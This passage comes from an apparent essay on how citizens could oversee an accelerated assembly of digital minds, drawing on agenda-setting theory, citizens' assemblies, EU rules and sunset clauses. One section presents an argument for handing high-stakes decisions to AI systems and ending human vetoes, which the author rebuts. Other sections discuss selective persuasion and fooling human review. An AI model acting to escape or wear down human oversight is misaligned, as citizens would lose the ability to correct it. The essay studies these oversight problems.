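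The size of the electorate may matter too. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* finds that large districts in Oregon from 1981 to 1986 used low fallback budgets and hints of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like the budget-maximising setter, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps officials in small districts are restrained by having to face their neighbours, which would have little effect on an assembly that serves ten million people.

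### What a faster setter could do

Oregon's officials were not very good at judging what voters would accept. More than a third of them lost their first vote, and Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that they learned from the result. This helped voters, because a proposer who doesn't know the voters' limit has to stay well below it to be safe. Suppose voters would accept anything up to 70, but the assembly's estimate of that limit has a standard deviation of 10 points. To be 95 per cent sure of winning, the assembly can propose no more than about 54. If it reduces the standard deviation to 1 point, it can propose 68.

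Members with centuries to think could study every past vote, survey and speech, and so learn much more from the existing evidence than Oregon's superintendents could. New evidence would come no faster, so their estimate of the limit of what voters would accept would improve quickly and then stall until the next poll or referendum. If citizens published detailed results for every neighbourhood, they would help the assembly find that limit, but they need the same figures to check that the count was honest.

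The assembly could also combine measures. Suppose the median voter values a new housing programme at 10 points and would lose 8 points from the pension transfer. The transfer fails on its own, but a package of the two is worth 2 points to this voter, who accepts it. The assembly can attach almost anything to a popular measure as long as voters lose slightly less from the addition than they gain from the popular measure. It could make about 2.1 million packages of five from 50 measures. A member at s = 1,000 who spent one subjective minute on each package, without a break, would finish in a day and a half.

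Packages don't always help a proposal, because each added part may give somebody a new reason to vote no. Hessami, in *How do voters react to complex choices in a direct democracy*, counts the subjects in 153 Swiss federal proposals and notes that theory alone doesn't settle whether complexity wins or loses votes. But an assembly that can examine two million packages only needs to find one that passes, even if packages lose votes on average. Limiting each ballot question to one subject would block the crudest combinations, provided that judges who think at ordinary human speed decide what counts as one subject.

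### How majorities can vote themselves somewhere nobody wants

A setter can also use a series of votes. For example, three equal groups of citizens, A, B and C, might share a budget of 100. Each group wants as much as possible for itself, and the assembly keeps whatever is left. In each vote, citizens choose between the current division and one new proposal.

| Vote | A gets | B gets | C gets | Assembly keeps | Groups voting yes |
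|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any vote | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | – |
| First | 35 | 35 | 0 | 30 | A and B |
| Second | 40 | 0 | 5 | 55 | A and C |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 10 | 85 | B and C |

Two-thirds of the citizens approved each step, and each group was in the majority twice. Yet all three groups ended up far worse off, and the assembly's share rose from 10 to 85.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this is a general problem. When voters decide two or more issues at once and prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal, no outcome beats every other in a majority vote, except in special cases. Whoever controls the agenda can then use a series of majority votes to move from any outcome to any other, including outcomes that every voter considers terrible. This can't happen on the single scale used earlier, because there the median voter's favourite beats every alternative.

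The theorem assumes that citizens judge each proposal without thinking about the next one. If group A had foreseen the third vote, it would have said no in the second and kept its 35. But it is hard for citizens to look ahead when the assembly has had centuries of thinking time to plan the sequence. Speed makes it easier for the assembly to find a sequence of proposals that will pass among ten million people, whose preferences don't fall neatly into three groups. It doesn't allow more referendums. At ten a year, the three steps take about four months at any value of s.

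Voters could let people outside the assembly put proposals on the ballot, so that the assembly no longer controls the agenda. Rival drafts, which a citizens' assembly could write, would weaken the take-it-or-leave-it threat. But they don't guarantee a stable result. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, open competition can leave three voters switching from one proposal to another without settling, whereas a single agenda setter always produces a decision.

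Another safeguard would require each proposal to beat both the current arrangement and the one in force some years earlier. In the example, the first proposal would still pass, but the second would fail because groups B and C both prefer the original 30 to what it offers them. The assembly could then take 30 but not 85.

### Should the past have a veto over the future?

All these safeguards keep outcomes close to what citizens now want, which is good only if what they want is right. Yudkowsky (2004) raised this difficulty in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He proposed that it should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He also considered letting the programmers see the predicted result before they start the system for good, and asked whether the past should have a veto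 over the future.

Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, while others would be horrified that federal law had imposed abolition on every state. Even most abolitionists, he thinks, would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was such a good idea if it led there. He concludes that a good future will inevitably contain something that horrifies people today, because moral improvement means that some of their views are wrong.

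An assembly at s = 1,000 lives through 200 years in 73 days, and about 274 years during a 100-day referendum campaign. A vote at the end of that campaign would therefore be like asking people in 1800 to approve decisions made in 2074.

The example shows that horror is weak evidence against a proposal, but it doesn't make horror evidence in favour. Americans of 1800 would also have been horrified, rightly, by the death camps and nuclear weapons of the twentieth century. They and their descendants never had to approve two centuries of change at once. Each generation mostly judged smaller changes, though a civil war, the courts and protests by people who could not vote brought about much of the change. The imagined abolitionist who turns against abolition because of where it leads shows the problem with judging two centuries as one package. An assembly could ask citizens to approve a change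 in stages and let them live with each stage before voting on the next, but McKelvey's theorem gives reason to worry about stages too.

Yudkowsky holds that in everyday life, if a man called Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's answer settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He says people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering with them for their own good. He exempts superintelligent AI from this rule and says it needs different precautions. An emulated politician would start with both human weaknesses, so the rule seems to apply.

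Yudkowsky also suggests treating a warning differently from a demand. In his example, if our distant descendants will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Later in the essay, he decides that rules of this kind should probably not be fixed in the AI from the start. Citizens could likewise respond differently to the assembly's warnings and demands. If it warns them that they are treating digital minds cruelly, they could agree to pause the treatment on weaker evidence than they would need to hand over a tenth of the pension budget.

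### The Last Judge

One possible safeguard is what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the future the AI would bring about and could only approve or reject it. He doesn't commit to the idea, and he expects the judge's task to be hard. In one of his examples, the AI helps infants to grow into strange minds that never become human. The judge sees bereft parents but also wise-sounding philosophical justifications, and must decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky says that he wouldn't get ten such questions right himself.

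Like the Last Judge, a referendum gives only a yes or no, even when ten million people vote. Voters can't approve half of a proposal or ask for a trial in one town first. If they refuse, the assembly doesn't learn whether they objected to the aim, the cost or the people who would benefit, so it would be worth surveying voters about their reasons alongside the ballot.

Having millions of voters judge a proposal helps only if their mistakes are independent and they are right more often than wrong. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently had a 51 per cent chance of judging correctly, a majority of ten million would almost certainly be right, but at 49 per cent it would almost certainly be wrong. A larger electorate therefore makes the wrong answer more certain when a proposal offends a prejudice most voters share.

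*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on LessWrong, warns that such a judge could make people careless. It considers a judge whose mind the designers have first extrapolated, much as Yudkowsky would extrapolate humanity's wishes. A team might launch a dangerous AI only because it trusts the judge to stop it, and the judge might then fail. Or the judge might keep saying no until sensible people, afraid that a rival will launch first, decide that the judge must be broken and switch it off. Similarly, an assembly could decide that the voters' judgment is faulty if they keep rejecting its best ideas.

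In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a similar preview, in which a question-answering AI predicts what a more powerful one would do. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also show the project's sponsors that the planned future isn't what they hoped for, and make them less willing to go along with it. The AI researcher Katja Grace replied that preventing a catastrophe matters far more, and that people who think their AI might destroy the world would not give up an effective test because a sponsor might ask for a larger share. She added that if designers want to keep sponsors from knowing who will gain, they could leave part of the outcome to chance.

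Grace was more worried that human review would not work. If an AI has failed to learn some subtle part of what people value, it can't pick out the parts of its plan that they would dislike. An assembly that writes the official summary of its own proposal would have the same problem. Its members might in good faith leave out the most alarming consequence because after several centuries it no longer alarms them. Opponents of the measure who think at ordinary speed should therefore write part of the voters' booklet.

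Grace also thought that review needs plenty of human labour for each AI. In the running example, citizens outnumber the members 100,000 to one. At s = 1,000, the citizens together still do 100 hours of thinking for every hour the members do, though they spend hardly any of it on politics. At s = 1,000,000, the members do ten times as much thinking as all the citizens together.

### The case for giving up the veto

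*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, preferably systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values as a result. Such systems could be much more intelligent than people and, because their makers can shape their character, also more compassionate and honest. Nearly every past society practised some terrible wrong that its members accepted, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. The largest wrong of the future might be the neglect of digital minds, which could vastly outnumber humans.

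Bentham's Bulldog argues that the usual compromise, in which the AI advises and humans decide, would fail where the advice matters most. People readily correct errors they aren't attached to, so the most important remaining corrections are also the ones they are most likely to refuse. If an amateur could veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, Carlsen would play worse. Most people also accept that later generations will take over with values their predecessors would have disliked. On this view, giving ordinary-speed citizens a veto is like giving the Americans of 1800 a veto over later generations, except that today's citizens are still alive and could learn better.

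The essay sets demanding conditions for a hand-off. People should first have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming and are excellent at philosophy. The systems should change their preferences only for good reasons, and should have done well on low-stakes decisions and then as advisers on important ones. An early hand-off should ideally be reversible through a legal process.

The chess comparison depends on Carlsen wanting to win. Citizens need a veto because they don't know whether their representatives are still acting in their interest. If somebody had paid Carlsen to lose, even an amateur could help by forbidding him to give away his queen for nothing. The amateur would miss subtle ways of losing, and would do harm if he interfered with every move. Limiting the veto to a few drastic, recognisable acts would avoid most of that harm.

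Bentham's Bulldog could reply that citizens should test the AI instead of judging each of its decisions. Patients trust surgeons without being able to judge every cut, and citizens might trust a tested AI in the same way. But the case for reflective systems is that their values will change after the test, so the test result soon goes out of date.

The essay also questions whether keeping power in human hands is the cautious choice, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Humans have done this, but citizens who keep power can still hand it over later. Once they do, they can take it back only if far more capable minds let them.

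### Whether a wrong refusal can be put right

Voters can reverse a mistaken refusal, so it may turn out to be only a delay. In February 1959, Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in federal elections, but in February 1971 they voted almost two to one in favour. The argument for women's suffrage was just as good in 1959, and it could still be made when enough men were ready to accept it.

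The same example shows that delay can harm people who have no vote in the decision. Swiss women waited another twelve years for the vote, and those who died in the meantime never got it. Digital minds would be in the same position if only ordinary citizens took part. For a digital mind at s = 1,000, twelve calendar years are 12,000 subjective ones. If a proposal would end its suffering, making it wait for the next referendum is close to rejecting the proposal. Citizens could reduce this harm by agreeing at once to reversible measures that stop the suffering, and taking longer over irreversible transfers of money and power.

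Voters can also reverse a refusal only if someone has the right to bring the proposal back, and a corrupt assembly can use that right to wear them down. The earlier example, with 80 insights, 20 betrayals and voters who judge nine in ten correctly, can be extended to repeated votes by assuming that voters judge afresh each time.

| Vote | Further advances passed | Further betrayals passed |
|---|---|---|
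| First | 72 | 2 |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Third | 0.72 | 1.62 |

The second vote passes most of the good proposals that voters wrongly refused the first time. The third passes more betrayals than advances. If a betrayal is more than four times as bad as a lost advance, even the second vote does more harm than good. Real voters don't start afresh each time. They remember the last campaign and may have new evidence. This is a reason to space the votes years apart, so that citizens have time to learn more about a proposal and don't approve it only because they are tired of refusing it.

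## Bodies that may propose but not enact

A body that can only propose may bring a proposal back, because doing so is part of the right to propose. Its draft has no force until somebody else adopts it.

### One cuts, the other chooses

The best-known defence of this arrangement is in *Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), by the English political writer Harrington. In his example, two girls have to share a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the first has good reason to cut evenly. Harrington thought that governments could work the same way. Among any twenty men who found a state, he expected about six to prove wiser than the rest. These six should form a senate that debates and proposes, and the other fourteen should decide, because a senate that both proposed and decided would serve its own interests. A third group, the magistrates, carries out the laws and answers to the people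 for how it does so.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the girl who cuts gets whichever piece the other leaves, while a senate that proposes a law doesn't have to take the worse half. The people can only accept or reject the law, and everyone then lives with the same result. Harrington's rule stops senators from enacting a self-serving law on their own but, as in the setter model, doesn't make them propose a fair one.

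A state could play the girls' game properly with things that divide into lots, though few laws divide so neatly. Suppose citizens and digital minds share a country's power stations. The fast assembly sorts the stations into two lots, citizens pick one, and the digital minds get the other. If the assembly can predict that citizens will pick whichever lot looks larger, it can make a lot worth 40 look larger than one worth 60. Citizens could defeat this by tossing a coin. They would then get 50 on average, however well the assembly disguised the lots, though they might be unlucky in any one division.

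### The European Commission's right of initiative

The European Union also separates proposing laws from deciding on them. *The EU agenda and the right of initiative* (Best, 2020) explains that, with a few exceptions, the European Parliament and the Council can adopt a law only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted it. They may amend the draft, so they have more freedom than voters in a referendum. But if the Commission strongly disagrees with an amendment, it can insist on unanimity in the Council, and as a last resort it can withdraw the proposal.

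The founding countries differed greatly in size, and they wanted an independent body to look after the general interest. The voting rules still reflect this. A law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments if the Commission proposed it, and at least 20 if it didn't. This makes it hard for a few large countries to push a law through at the expense of small ones, while the Commission still can't enact its own proposals.

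But the Commission can keep subjects off the agenda. Parliament may ask for a proposal but can't require one, and Best reports that the Commission followed up only eight of 26 such requests between 2010 and 2019. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, counts 25 requests in the 2019–24 parliament and says the system works fairly well. The presidents of the two institutions have since signed a revised working agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions revise 13-year-old pact to deepen collaboration in crises, laws*. The European Parliament's *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission* says it strengthens the follow-up to Parliament's requests, including requests to repeal laws.

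Repeal matters more when the proposer can change quickly. Suppose citizens approve a law in an assembly's first month and regret it two years later. If only the assembly may propose laws, citizens cannot repeal this one unless the assembly proposes it. At s = 1,000, its members have had 2,000 subjective years to grow attached to the law. A monopoly on proposing therefore protects every law already in force. Citizens could keep a right to propose repeals, since proposing a repeal requires much less expertise than drafting a new law.

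### What happened when citizens' assemblies proposed

In a citizens' assembly, a few ordinary people study a question for months and then recommend an answer. Assemblies whose recommendations go to a public vote are the nearest thing to a real test of an accelerated assembly.

British Columbia set up an assembly of 160 citizens in January 2004 to examine how the province elected its legislature. Under the existing system, the governing party had won the 1996 election with fewer votes than its main rival, and the Liberals had won 77 of the 79 seats in 2001 with 57 per cent of the vote. The assembly voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote (STV), in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members.

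In British Columbia's May 2005 referendum, 57.69 per cent of voters supported the proposed electoral system, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, according to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005). The proposal failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent. Voters considered the same system again in 2009, when 39.1 per cent supported it, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia.

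In 2005 many people seem to have voted for the assembly more than for its proposal. In advance polls, only a third of the population had heard of the assembly or the referendum (Lang 2007). *Who Killed BC-STV?* (Carty, Cutler and Fournier 2009) reports surveys of voters in both campaigns. In 2005, those who knew about the assembly were far more likely to vote yes, especially if they knew that its members were ordinary people and not government appointees. By 2009 this effect had almost disappeared. Voters still knew little about STV, averaging 2.5 correct answers out of six, but now they judged it mainly by their views on elections. Liberal supporters had split evenly in 2005, but in 2009, with their party securely in power, only about one in five voted for a change.

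Pilon (2010), in *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, puts more blame on the politicians. The government spent $5.5 million on the assembly but only $800,000 on telling voters about the referendum. More than half of those who voted no in 2005 said afterwards that they didn't feel knowledgeable enough. For the second vote, the government also changed the ballot to say that the assembly had "proposed" STV rather than "recommended" it. Carty and colleagues agree that the wording may have mattered. The surveys can't cleanly separate these causes, but under either explanation, support for an unchanged proposal fell by almost 19 points without voters learning much more about it.

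### Ireland in 2018 and 2024

Ireland's constitution banned abortion in almost all circumstances. Between 2016 and 2018, an assembly of 99 citizens chosen by lot heard experts, discussed the ban along with other subjects, and recommended a referendum and much more liberal laws. A parliamentary committee took a similar view. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. Turnout was 64 per cent, according to *The Irish abortion referendum* (Palese, 2018).

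*The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) analysed an exit poll that included three factual questions about the assembly. Each correct answer raised the odds of a yes vote by about 41 per cent, even among people with similar views on abortion, religion and party. Trust in the assembly made no measurable difference.

This is weak evidence that the assembly persuaded anyone. One question was whether the assembly had included only people who favoured repealing the ban. It hadn't, but an opponent of repeal might easily have believed that it had, so a wrong answer could reflect hostility as much as ignorance. Opinion had also been shifting for decades. Among voters under 25, 87 per cent favoured repeal, compared with 30 per cent of those over 75. The assembly may have shown politicians that it was safe to follow public opinion, which is useful but different from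 changing it.

A later assembly considered gender equality and made 45 recommendations in 2021. One concerned a clause in the constitution about a woman's life within the home. According to I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, the assembly wanted a gender-neutral clause that would oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and in the wider community. The government put a narrower text to the vote, covering only care within the family. This caused great disappointment, according to Verfassungsblog (2024).

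In March 2024, 73.9 per cent of voters rejected the care amendment, the highest no vote in any Irish referendum (McMorrow, 2024, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*). On the same day, 67.7 per cent rejected an amendment on the definition of the family (Maguire, Ryan and colleagues, 2024, *Family and Care referendums defeated by huge margins*).

Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) asked 3,557 people leaving polling stations why they voted as they did. People who voted No on care most often mentioned a lack of clarity or information (25 per cent), no need for change (16 per cent) and problems with the wording (12 per cent). The survey underrepresents No voters, probably because more of them refused to take part. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* adds that the assembly got little attention because it met online during the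 pandemic, and that the government called the vote hastily. Since the ballot text wasn't the assembly's own, the result shows little about whether voters would have followed the assembly, but it does show how much power lies with whoever turns a recommendation into a ballot question.

### Chile's elected convention

Chile let voters elect the people who would draft its proposed constitution. In October 2020, after mass protests, 78 per cent voted for a new constitution, and a similar share chose a fully elected convention to write it. The convention elected in May 2021 had 155 members, many of them independents on the left. Parties of the right won 37 seats, too few to block anything under the convention's two-thirds rule. After a year's work, the convention proposed a constitution of 388 articles that would have made Chile a "plurinational" state, with new rights and autonomy for Indigenous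 peoples. In September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected it.

Chileans rejected the draft partly because the electorate had changed. Voting was voluntary when they chose the convention, and about 43 per cent took part. It was compulsory when they voted on the draft, and about twice as many people voted. The convention also damaged its own reputation. One member, who had become known as a cancer patient campaigning for better health care, admitted that he didn't have cancer. When the polling firm Cadem asked people who had voted against the draft for their reasons, many mentioned distrust of the convention, and many objected to plurinationality.

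Chile then elected a second body, this time dominated by the right. Voters rejected its draft too, by 56 per cent to 44, in December 2023. Both bodies were elected, worked at ordinary human speed and could read the opinion polls, but they still misjudged what the country would accept.

| Vote | Proposers | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | 160 citizens | 57.7% (60% needed) |
| British Columbia, 2009 | Same assembly's proposal | 39.1% |
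| Ireland, abortion, 2018 | 99 citizens, then parliament | 66.4% |
| Ireland, care, 2024 | 99 citizens, but the government narrowed the text | 26.1% |
| Chile, 2022 | Elected convention, mostly left-wing | 38% |
| Chile, 2023 | Elected council, mostly right-wing | 44% |

### How far the analogy holds

Like fast representatives, members of these assemblies can think about a question far more than voters do. If a member in British Columbia spent 300 hours on voting systems and an ordinary voter spent one, the member did 300 times as much thinking about the question. That ratio is well within the range that matters for fast representatives.

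The total amount of thinking is very different, though, since a member at s = 1,000 does 300 hours of it in 18 minutes of calendar time. The citizens' assemblies are therefore a fair test of only about the first 18 minutes of a fast assembly. The citizens went home between meetings, talked to their families and paid the same taxes as everyone else. They had time to learn about a subject but hardly enough to become different people. They also handled only a few questions before disbanding, while a fast assembly would keep sending proposals.

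The referendums also show only whether voters followed the proposers, not whether they should have. Suiter and Reidy (2020), in *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates*, come closer to the second question by finding that Irish votes matched voters' own core values better when a deliberative phase had come before the referendum. That is encouraging, but the votes included marriage and abortion, on which most people can tell which answer fits their values. This would be harder to tell for a proposal about the moral status of digital minds, and using voters' present values as the test would count against a proposal that was right to challenge them.

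### Lafont's objection to blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that it would be a mistake for voters to trust such assemblies so much that they simply approved whatever was recommended, even if the recommendations were good. Citizens have to obey the laws, so they should be able to see them as ones they can reasonably accept. If they defer blindly, they obey rules whose reasons they neither know nor share, and to that extent other people rule them.

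Defenders of citizens' assemblies often say that the members mirror the public. Lafont replies that deliberation changes the members' opinions, as it is meant to, so the better it works, the less their conclusions resemble the public's. An outsider also can't assume that he would have reached the majority's conclusion. A voter in British Columbia who had sat through the whole process might have sided with the 146 members in the majority or the seven in the minority. Lafont would still use citizens' assemblies to start public debates and challenge existing policies, but not to settle questions for everyone else.

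The best reply to Lafont is that voters already defer, often to people who deserve it less. Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in 2015 that most citizens can't study most issues and must decide whom to trust, and that a citizens' assembly can be a better choice than a party or a campaign. Its members have no seats to defend, have heard both sides, and live much like other voters. Voters can check these reasons without studying the issue, so their trust isn't blind. Lafont's alternative, a wide public debate, also takes time that voters don't have. A province that holds one on a single question probably neglects several others.

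This reply is persuasive for British Columbia, but much less so for a fast assembly. Voters could trust the 160 members because those members were still like them. By the end of a referendum campaign, a member at s = 1,000 has spent centuries away from anything like a voter's life, so voters no longer have the main reason to trust that member. Members chosen by lot would grow unlike voters as quickly as elected ones. Citizens could more sensibly defer to an ordinary-speed assembly that had spent some months examining the fast assembly's proposal.

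### How proposing turns into ruling

Harrington expected ordinary people to defer to wiser ones, and he approved. In his example, the fourteen "hang upon their lips as children upon their fathers'" when the wiser six speak. But the six govern if the fourteen never reject their proposals.

If citizens have accepted 200 proposals in a row, it could mean that the assembly is excellent, that it proposes only what will pass, or that citizens have stopped reading. Even able people defer to experts when they are confused. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court on a technical case about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Citizens could test their own scrutiny by giving a review panel ten proposals a year, each containing a serious flaw hidden by outside experts. If the panel finds only two of the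 flaws, its approval of other proposals is weak evidence that they are sound.

Sometimes citizens know that they don't understand a proposal. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particular way to build a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that people can't follow. They can either approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

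There is often a third option, which is to ask for the best design that people can follow. Suppose the inscrutable design is worth 100 if the assembly is honest, the best intelligible one is worth 70, and a betrayal would cost 1,000. If p is the chance of betrayal, citizens should choose the inscrutable design only if

100(1 − p) − 1,000p > 70,

which means that p must be below about 2.7 per cent. If a trial run could limit the cost of a betrayal to 100, they could accept a p of up to 15 per cent. This helps with accelerators, because a bad one produces bad results. It helps less with a proposal to change what counts as a good result.

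A propose-only body can also govern through small decisions that need no vote. Once an EU law is in force, the Commission may adopt "implementing acts" to apply it uniformly and, where the law allows, "delegated acts" to change its inessential parts. Best notes that Parliament or the Council may object to a delegated act. But somebody must notice the act first, and the line between essential and inessential parts isn't always clear.

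Suppose voters approve a law that pays a pension to every resident over 66, and leave the assembly to define "resident" and "over 66". If the assembly includes digital minds and counts subjective years, a mind running at s = 1,000 qualifies 24 days after it starts. The assembly could move more money with that definition than with the pension transfer that voters would have refused. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains that American courts try to prevent this by requiring Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over a question of major importance. A simpler safeguard, suggested by Harrington's third group, is to have people other than the proposers carry out the laws, so that every definition comes from somebody citizens can question at ordinary speed.

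### Learning from a speaker with an interest

Before a vote, citizens will learn about most proposals from the body that wants them to pass. That body can mislead citizens without lying. If there are 500 facts in favour of a measure and 500 against, it can publish only the 30 that best support its case, and it has had centuries of subjective time to choose them.

AI systems already give some idea of what a well-prepared speaker can do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The models changed more minds when they filled their answers with factual claims, but methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A voter can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, so the number of claims may seem like evidence.

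In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins explain when people can learn from a speaker who may want to mislead them. It helps if listeners believe that the speaker knows the subject and shares their interests. If interests differ, the speaker may still have a reason to be truthful when there is a penalty for lying, when somebody might verify the statement, or when listeners can see that making it took effort or money. They tested this with coin tosses. One person saw how a coin had landed and reported it to another, who earned money for guessing correctly. If the speaker gained from wrong guesses, listeners had little reason to believe the report. When they added a penalty for lying or a good chance of verification, speakers were more truthful and listeners could profit from their advice.

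Speed affects each of these conditions differently. A fast member clearly knows more. Shared interests are the most dangerous condition to rely on, because voters can go on believing in them after they no longer exist. Voters who elected a familiar neighbour, for example, may trust her face and voice long after her values have changed. Verification can go no faster than the people doing the checking, unless citizens have rival fast advisers, whom they must also decide whether to trust.

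Citizens can learn little from the visible effort behind a proposal, as with the members' videos, because a member at s = 1,000 can spend ten subjective years on it between Monday and Friday. They could learn more from a sacrifice that doesn't shrink with speed. If members believe that pension money should go to digital minds, they could give up any claim to it for themselves and their copies, or pay for a trial from their own hardware budget. They might still be wrong, but citizens could at least rule out the simplest kind of greed.

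### Duties to give reasons, publish dissent and offer options

Courts that review government agencies have some experience with proposers who know more than their overseers. An American court often can't tell whether an agency has chosen the right limit for a pollutant. Caputo (2025) explains that it can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons. Those reasons must be the ones the agency acted on, not plausible ones devised afterwards.

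That last requirement would be hard to enforce against a fast assembly. A court can compare an agency's explanation with its files, but the assembly's files would run to centuries of debate, and members could write a convincing false record in an afternoon. Caputo suggests that interpretability research, which tries to read an AI system's internal workings, might one day reveal the system's reasons better than anyone can discover a human official's. Until then, citizens could check whether the assembly's reasons are consistent, even without following the philosophy. If the assembly says that digital minds deserve money because they suffer, it should also support spending on others that suffer, such as farm animals. If it doesn't, either that wasn't the real reason or the assembly owes citizens another one.

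Requiring reasons can also make decisions slow and explanations long. Caputo (2026) describes how an American agency took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to what the law calls a "concise" statement. A fast assembly could write 200 pages very quickly, so citizens should limit the length of the main explanation and let members put the rest in an archive for specialists.

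A duty to publish dissent requires less effort from readers. In British Columbia, two dissenting members of the assembly helped launch the campaign against STV, so voters heard objections from people who had studied the subject as long as its supporters had. In Chile, the right-wing minority could not block the draft, but the minority's complaints were an early sign that many voters would reject it. In a fast assembly, dissenting members would know a proposal's weak points and could save citizens years of searching. They should have their own statement in the voters' booklet.

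Unanimity would offer limited reassurance. The members may agree because the argument is good or because their views have all drifted in the same direction. If citizens reward unanimous proposals, members will also have a reason to settle their disagreements in private. A long record without dissent should make citizens more suspicious.

In 1992 New Zealand asked voters whether to replace their voting system and which of four alternatives they preferred. About 85 per cent wanted a change, and 70 per cent of those who picked an alternative chose the same one. That alternative defeated the existing system in a binding referendum a year later. Voters thus chose the alternative themselves and had a year to consider it before the binding vote.

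If the assembly writes every option, though, it can offer its favourite alongside three that nobody would want. At least one option should come from its dissenters and another from ordinary-speed citizens. For the pension money, voters might then choose between the full transfer, a small fund that ends if the trial fails, and a ban on cruelty to digital minds that moves no money. The assembly could still argue for the transfer, but voters who cared about digital minds could help them without approving it.

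## Sunset clauses

If citizens approve a fund for digital minds and later regret it, someone normally has to propose a repeal and win a majority for it. A sunset clause ends the fund on a set date unless a majority votes to keep it.

A sunset clause makes the most difference where several bodies must agree. Suppose two chambers and a president must all consent to any new law or repeal, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of favouring a law already in force. Without a sunset clause, the law ends only if all three want to end it, so its chance of surviving is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. With a sunset clause, it survives only if all three want to keep it, and the chance falls to 0.6³, or about 22 per cent.

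### Jefferson's nineteen years

The best-known early argument for making laws expire is in a letter of September 1789, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. Jefferson thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something without owning it, so in his view the dead have no claim to govern those who come after them. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that time.

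Jefferson anticipated the objection that a new generation could repeal any law it disliked. He answered that being able to repeal a law is not equivalent to having it expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from repealing it. Madison objected in 1790 that property depends on laws, so people would fight over it whenever those laws were about to lapse. He added that the living benefit from what the dead have built, and may owe something in return.

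At s = 1,000, the assembly's members experience 19 years in a week. But Jefferson's limit depends on deaths, and nearly all the citizens who approved a law are still alive a week later. The members are alive too, though they may no longer want what they wanted when they wrote the law. Jefferson's answer about repeal therefore applies to a fast assembly better than his 19-year calculation does, especially if the assembly controls which repeals reach the ballot.

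### Texas agencies and American guns

Texas has put expiry dates on state agencies since 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that an agency closes on its date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. Before that date, the agency evaluates itself, the commission's staff publish their own report, and the commission holds a public hearing and votes on its recommendations. An agency that is not renewed has up to a year to wind up its business.

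The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work. Outright abolition followed 7 per cent of reviews. An agency with a constant 7 per cent chance of abolition every 12 years would last about 170 years on average.

Many Texas agencies survive review in a different form, though, because the legislature has enacted 80 per cent of the sunset commission's recommendations since 2001. In 2025 it let the Texas Lottery Commission lapse after a critical review and gave the lottery to another department, with a further review due within a few years.

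A renewal bill that must pass also gives bargaining power to anyone who can delay it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used these bills to expand government. In 2017 Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up the renewal of five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, to get a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. He got the session, and the legislature renewed the agencies but did not pass the bathroom bill.

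A sunset clause can also end a popular law. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many new semi-automatic weapons, with a ten-year limit that helped the ban pass. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill by 90 votes to 8. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban ended that September, although polls suggested about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep it.

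### Section 702 and the surveillance that outlived its law

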